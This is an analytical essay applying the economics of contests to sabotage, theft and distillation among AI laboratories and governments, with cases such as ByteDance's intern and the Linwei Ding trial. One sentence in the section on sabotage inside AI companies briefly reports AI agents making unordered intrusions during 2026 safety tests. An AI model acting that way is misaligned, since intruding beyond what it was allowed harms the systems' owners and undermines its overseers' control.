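Lazear's remedy was to narrow the gap between winning and losing. Tan's proposal that the winner of an AGI race share the prize with the loser would do the same. Contestants also work less hard when they have less to gain, which is a drawback for an employer, but people who think AI is advancing too fast might welcome it.

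Economists use "sabotage" broadly. One of the survey's examples is a company whose advertisements about an ingredient in a competitor's soups cut that competitor's sales by 4–5%. Another is the National Cash Register Company, which in the 1890s sent salesmen to follow its rivals' salesmen from shop to shop and talk customers into cancelling their orders. Neither company damaged its rivals' products or equipment, so similar tactics in an AI race would count as hard competition.

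### Two laboratories or five

In this invented example, every laboratory starts with a strength of 10, and its chance of winning is its share of the total. For the same money, a laboratory can raise its own strength to 12 or cut one rival's to 8. The last row shows what would happen if it could weaken all its rivals at once.

| The laboratory's chance of winning | Two laboratories | Five laboratories |
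| --- | --- | --- |
| At the start | 50% | 20% |
| After improving itself | 54.5% | 23.1% |
| After weakening one rival | 55.6% | 20.8% |
| After weakening every rival | 55.6% | 23.8% |

Suppose laboratories are competing for a prize worth 100, and each can spend 2 to improve itself or to weaken one rival. With two laboratories, improvement gains a laboratory 2.5 on average after costs, and sabotage gains it 3.6. With five, improvement still gains 1.1, but sabotage loses 1.2, because the victim's chance of winning falls by 3.3 percentage points and the other four laboratories share that equally, although three of them did nothing. Konrad (2000), in *Sabotage in Rent-Seeking Contests*, found the same effect in a model of lobbying and called sabotage a "small number" phenomenon.

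Weakening every rival at once avoids this problem because no other competitor shares the benefit. A company might do this legally by buying up scarce chips or lobbying for rules that only it can easily meet. Having many competitors therefore protects laboratories more from an attack on one of them than from obstruction that affects them all.

The strongest contestant usually draws the most sabotage. Suppose one of the five laboratories has a strength of 20, and an attack destroys a fifth of its target's strength. A weaker laboratory then has a 16.7% chance of winning, which rises to 17.9% if it attacks the leader but only to 17.2% if it attacks an equal. If the best laboratory always wins, and the leader would beat all the others, slowing anyone but the leader achieves nothing. In some models, however, contestants eliminate weak rivals early.

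These models also assume that somebody always wins. Chowdhury and Gürtler point out that this may not be true of patent races, and it may not be true of AI either, since sabotage could delay a breakthrough for everyone.

### Evidence from sport and experiments

A 2009 rule change in judo provided a natural test of how penalties affect sabotage. It let fighters commit one defensive offence without a penalty, and such offences became more common. Fighters committed more of them against higher-ranked opponents. In Spanish football, teams committed more fouls after a win became worth three points instead of two, which widened the prize gap.

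Evidence from British horse racing suggests that competitors sabotage each other more when a contest is close. In some races the best horses carry extra weight to make the field more even, and jockeys in those races are more likely to obstruct one another. The leading American AI laboratories are only a few months apart, so by this reasoning they have more to gain from harming each other than they would if one were far ahead.

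Harbring and Irlenbusch (2011), in *Sabotage in Tournaments*, ran repeated contests in a laboratory and found that a wider gap between winners' and losers' pay produced more effort and more sabotage. Participants did less damage when the experimenters called it "sabotage". In a three-person experiment that Chowdhury and Gürtler describe, players who led at the start of the final round suffered the most sabotage. Other players expected this and worked less hard early on, but their effort recovered when the experimenters kept the interim scores secret. An AI company that keeps its best model in-house may gain some of the same protection, even if it does so mainly for other reasons.

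Researchers have hardly tested how the number of competitors affects sabotage. One experiment found that it made no difference, but each act of sabotage in that experiment harmed all opponents at once, so it didn't test Konrad's argument.

Most of the field evidence comes from sport, where referees and cameras record fouls. Companies seldom record sabotage, and economists have little data on it. The theory's predictions about AI companies therefore depend mostly on its logic.

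### Sabotage inside AI companies

No frontier AI laboratory has been publicly shown to have sabotaged another. The intrusions by AI agents during safety tests in 2026 don't count because nobody ordered them. The clearest cases of sabotage in AI happened within individual companies, among people who wanted more computing power.

In 2024 ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, accused an intern named Tian Keyu of disrupting his colleagues' training runs. An internal memo said he had tampered with code in June and July because he was unhappy with how his team allocated resources, according to SHINE's *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering, seeks US$1.1m*. ByteDance dismissed him in August, then sued him for 8 million yuan and a public apology. It said he had affected only one research project. It called rumours that the damage came to millions of dollars and more than 8,000 processors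 "seriously exaggerated", according to NDTV's *TikTok Maker Bytedance Sues Intern For AI Breach, Seeks 9 Crore*.

Tian at first blamed another intern and complained to the police that people were spreading lies about him, a company insider said in a report carried by United Daily News. He has since admitted to less than the memo alleged. He told Bloomberg in October 2026, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家, that he had shut down another intern's program in retaliation and to free computing power for other researchers. The court found that he had breached his contract and ordered him to pay 500,000 yuan, about 6% of what ByteDance had demanded, and to forfeit all his pay. The ruling doesn't establish that everything in the memo was true.

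United Daily News also repeated a claim that the training results had fluctuated and that ByteDance's engineers had failed to find the cause. If true, this supports Hendrycks and Khoja's view that a developer can mistake sabotage for ordinary bad luck. It would also make the lack of known cases between laboratories less reassuring, because a victim might not realise that anyone had attacked it.

Another engineer, in Beijing, deleted 89 terabytes of AI models and training data to free server space for personal use. The company's AI research came to a halt, and a court sent the engineer to prison and ordered damages, according to OECD's *Engineer Deliberately Deletes 89TB of AI Data, Halting Company Projects* (2026). (This is an automatically written entry in a database of AI incidents, so its details are less certain.)

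Lazear suggested keeping contestants physically apart so that they can't easily damage each other's work. An AI company can do something similar by limiting who is allowed to change or stop other people's training runs. This would also help against an insider working for a competitor or a foreign government.

### Theft and copying

Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, copied confidential files about the chips, networks and software that Google uses to train large AI models. Prosecutors said at his trial that he had moved more than 500 files to a personal account over roughly a year. While still working at Google, he founded a company in China to develop systems for training AI. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* quotes one of the company's documents on Google's computing platform: "we just need to replicate and upgrade it".

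In January 2026 a federal jury convicted Ding of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. But on 20 August the judge threw out the espionage counts because he found too little evidence that Ding had known or intended that his actions would benefit the Chinese government, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026).

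The trade-secret convictions stood, and on 1 September the judge sentenced Ding to one day less than 12 months in prison and ordered him to pay more than $189,000, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*. The standard range was zero to six months, which the judge considered too lenient. Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

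Ding's conduct was theft rather than sabotage, because Google kept its files and its computers still worked. Prosecutors linked him to two early-stage Chinese companies, one of them his own, so the case was not an example of one frontier laboratory stealing from another.

Distillation is harder to classify. In February 2026, OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek was still trying to copy American models through distillation. Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. It attributed more than 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax and only about 150,000 to DeepSeek, the best known of the three.

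These figures come from the accuser. The Chinese laboratories deny that distillation explains their progress, but that could be true even if they had copied a good deal, so their denials don't settle whether the campaigns happened.

Even if Anthropic's figures are right, distillation, or copying a model's answers, leaves the model and its chips undamaged. The leader loses some of its advantage because the follower improves. Distillation is therefore more like theft or breach of contract than sabotage.

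Chinese companies also sue each other over copied models. The Beijing Intellectual Property Court ruled that a rival had unlawfully built the structure and parameters of a ByteDance model into its own camera app, according to MLex's *ByteDance's Douyin wins appeal to safeguard its AI model via competition law* (2025). The model turned photographs into comic-style pictures. OECD's *China's First AI Model Infringement Case* (2026) describes what appears to be the same case as the first in China to protect a model's structure and parameters under unfair competition law. Since the rival had copied the model itself, the ruling doesn't settle whether a company may train on another model's answers.

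### Cutting off a competitor

OpenAI's dispute with Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, is an example of hard competition. SpaceX, whose Grok models compete with OpenAI's, bought Cursor. On 28 August 2026, OpenAI said it intended to end Cursor's access to its models and proposed 12 November as the date.

OpenAI gave Cursor 11 weeks' notice, didn't damage anything Cursor owned, and gave up a customer. But its decision made Cursor less useful to people who prefer OpenAI's models. Economists call this kind of tactic "raising rivals' costs", and research on sabotage also covers it.

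OpenAI may also have wanted to protect itself. If it had kept supplying Cursor, large numbers of its models' answers would have passed through a competitor's product, and the competitor might have used them for distillation. Outsiders cannot easily tell how much of a refusal to supply is self-defence and how much is meant to hurt a rival.

### What restrains companies

Companies have reasons not to sabotage each other that states mostly lack.

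| Restraint | How it affects a company | What might change under government control |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Criminal law | Employees who damage a rival's systems risk prison | A government seldom prosecutes people for following its orders |
| Competition law | Rivals can sue and regulators can investigate | Courts have little power over foreign governments |
| Reputation | Customers and researchers can leave | Secrecy could hide the attack, and some voters might approve of it |
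| Shared suppliers | A chipmaker or cloud company could refuse to serve a saboteur | The government could order domestic suppliers to continue |
| Shared investors | An investor in both companies loses if one damages the other | The government's wishes could override the investors' |

Fines alone may not be enough to deter sabotage. In the example with two laboratories, sabotage stops being better than honest work once its extra cost reaches about 1% of the prize. If the prize were $100 billion, that would be $1 billion, and with a one-in-ten chance of getting caught, the penalty would have to be $10 billion. By comparison, Ding has to pay more than $189,000 and Tian about $75,000. A company would face much larger claims, but the prospect of prison probably does more to deter the executives and engineers who would have to carry out the attack.

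The risk to their reputation deters talented individuals from sabotage less than one might expect. Months after ByteDance dismissed Tian, a paper on which he was lead author won an award at the 2024 NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. In October 2026, United Daily News reported that investors had put $30 million into his new AI company, valuing it at $200 million before it had a product or a name. A large laboratory has more to lose, since it asks banks and governments to trust it with their data. It would also need several employees to keep the sabotage secret, and any of them could later join a competitor or talk to a journalist.

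Investment and trade also tie the laboratories together. Google competes with Anthropic but invests in it and sells it computing power. Microsoft and Nvidia have invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic. These ties are weaker between American and Chinese companies, and export controls weaken them further.

### How a government takeover would change the incentives

If a government merged its country's laboratories, they would have little reason to sabotage each other. But if the United States and China both did this, the race would have two main contestants instead of many. By Konrad's reasoning, sabotage would then become more attractive, because each country would keep nearly the whole benefit of harming the other. Each might also see the prize as national survival rather than profit, which would widen the gap between winning and losing.

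Employees might also be more willing to take part if a government called the act national defence. In Harbring and Irlenbusch's experiment, people did less damage when the experimenters called it "sabotage".

The espionage charges against Ding failed because prosecutors couldn't prove that he intended to help the Chinese government or knew he was doing so. That would be easier to prove against someone who stole secrets for an openly state-run laboratory. But prosecutors might never get to try a thief who was a foreign intelligence officer working from abroad.

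Governments already intervene without owning a laboratory. In October 2026, two months after the judge rejected the espionage counts, the United States imposed sanctions on five Chinese entities tied to Ding, according to *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft* (Hess, 2026). A government could also encourage sabotage by letting companies know that it wouldn't prosecute attacks on foreign competitors.

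Most remedies for sabotage in the economics of contests need an organiser who can set the prizes and punish cheating. Governments and courts can do this for companies, but no one can reliably do it for rival superpowers, which would have to depend mainly on the threat of retaliation. In experiments, this threat deters sabotage if the victim can identify the saboteur. But when players can also retaliate against retaliation, the damage may escalate until they do nothing but harm each other.
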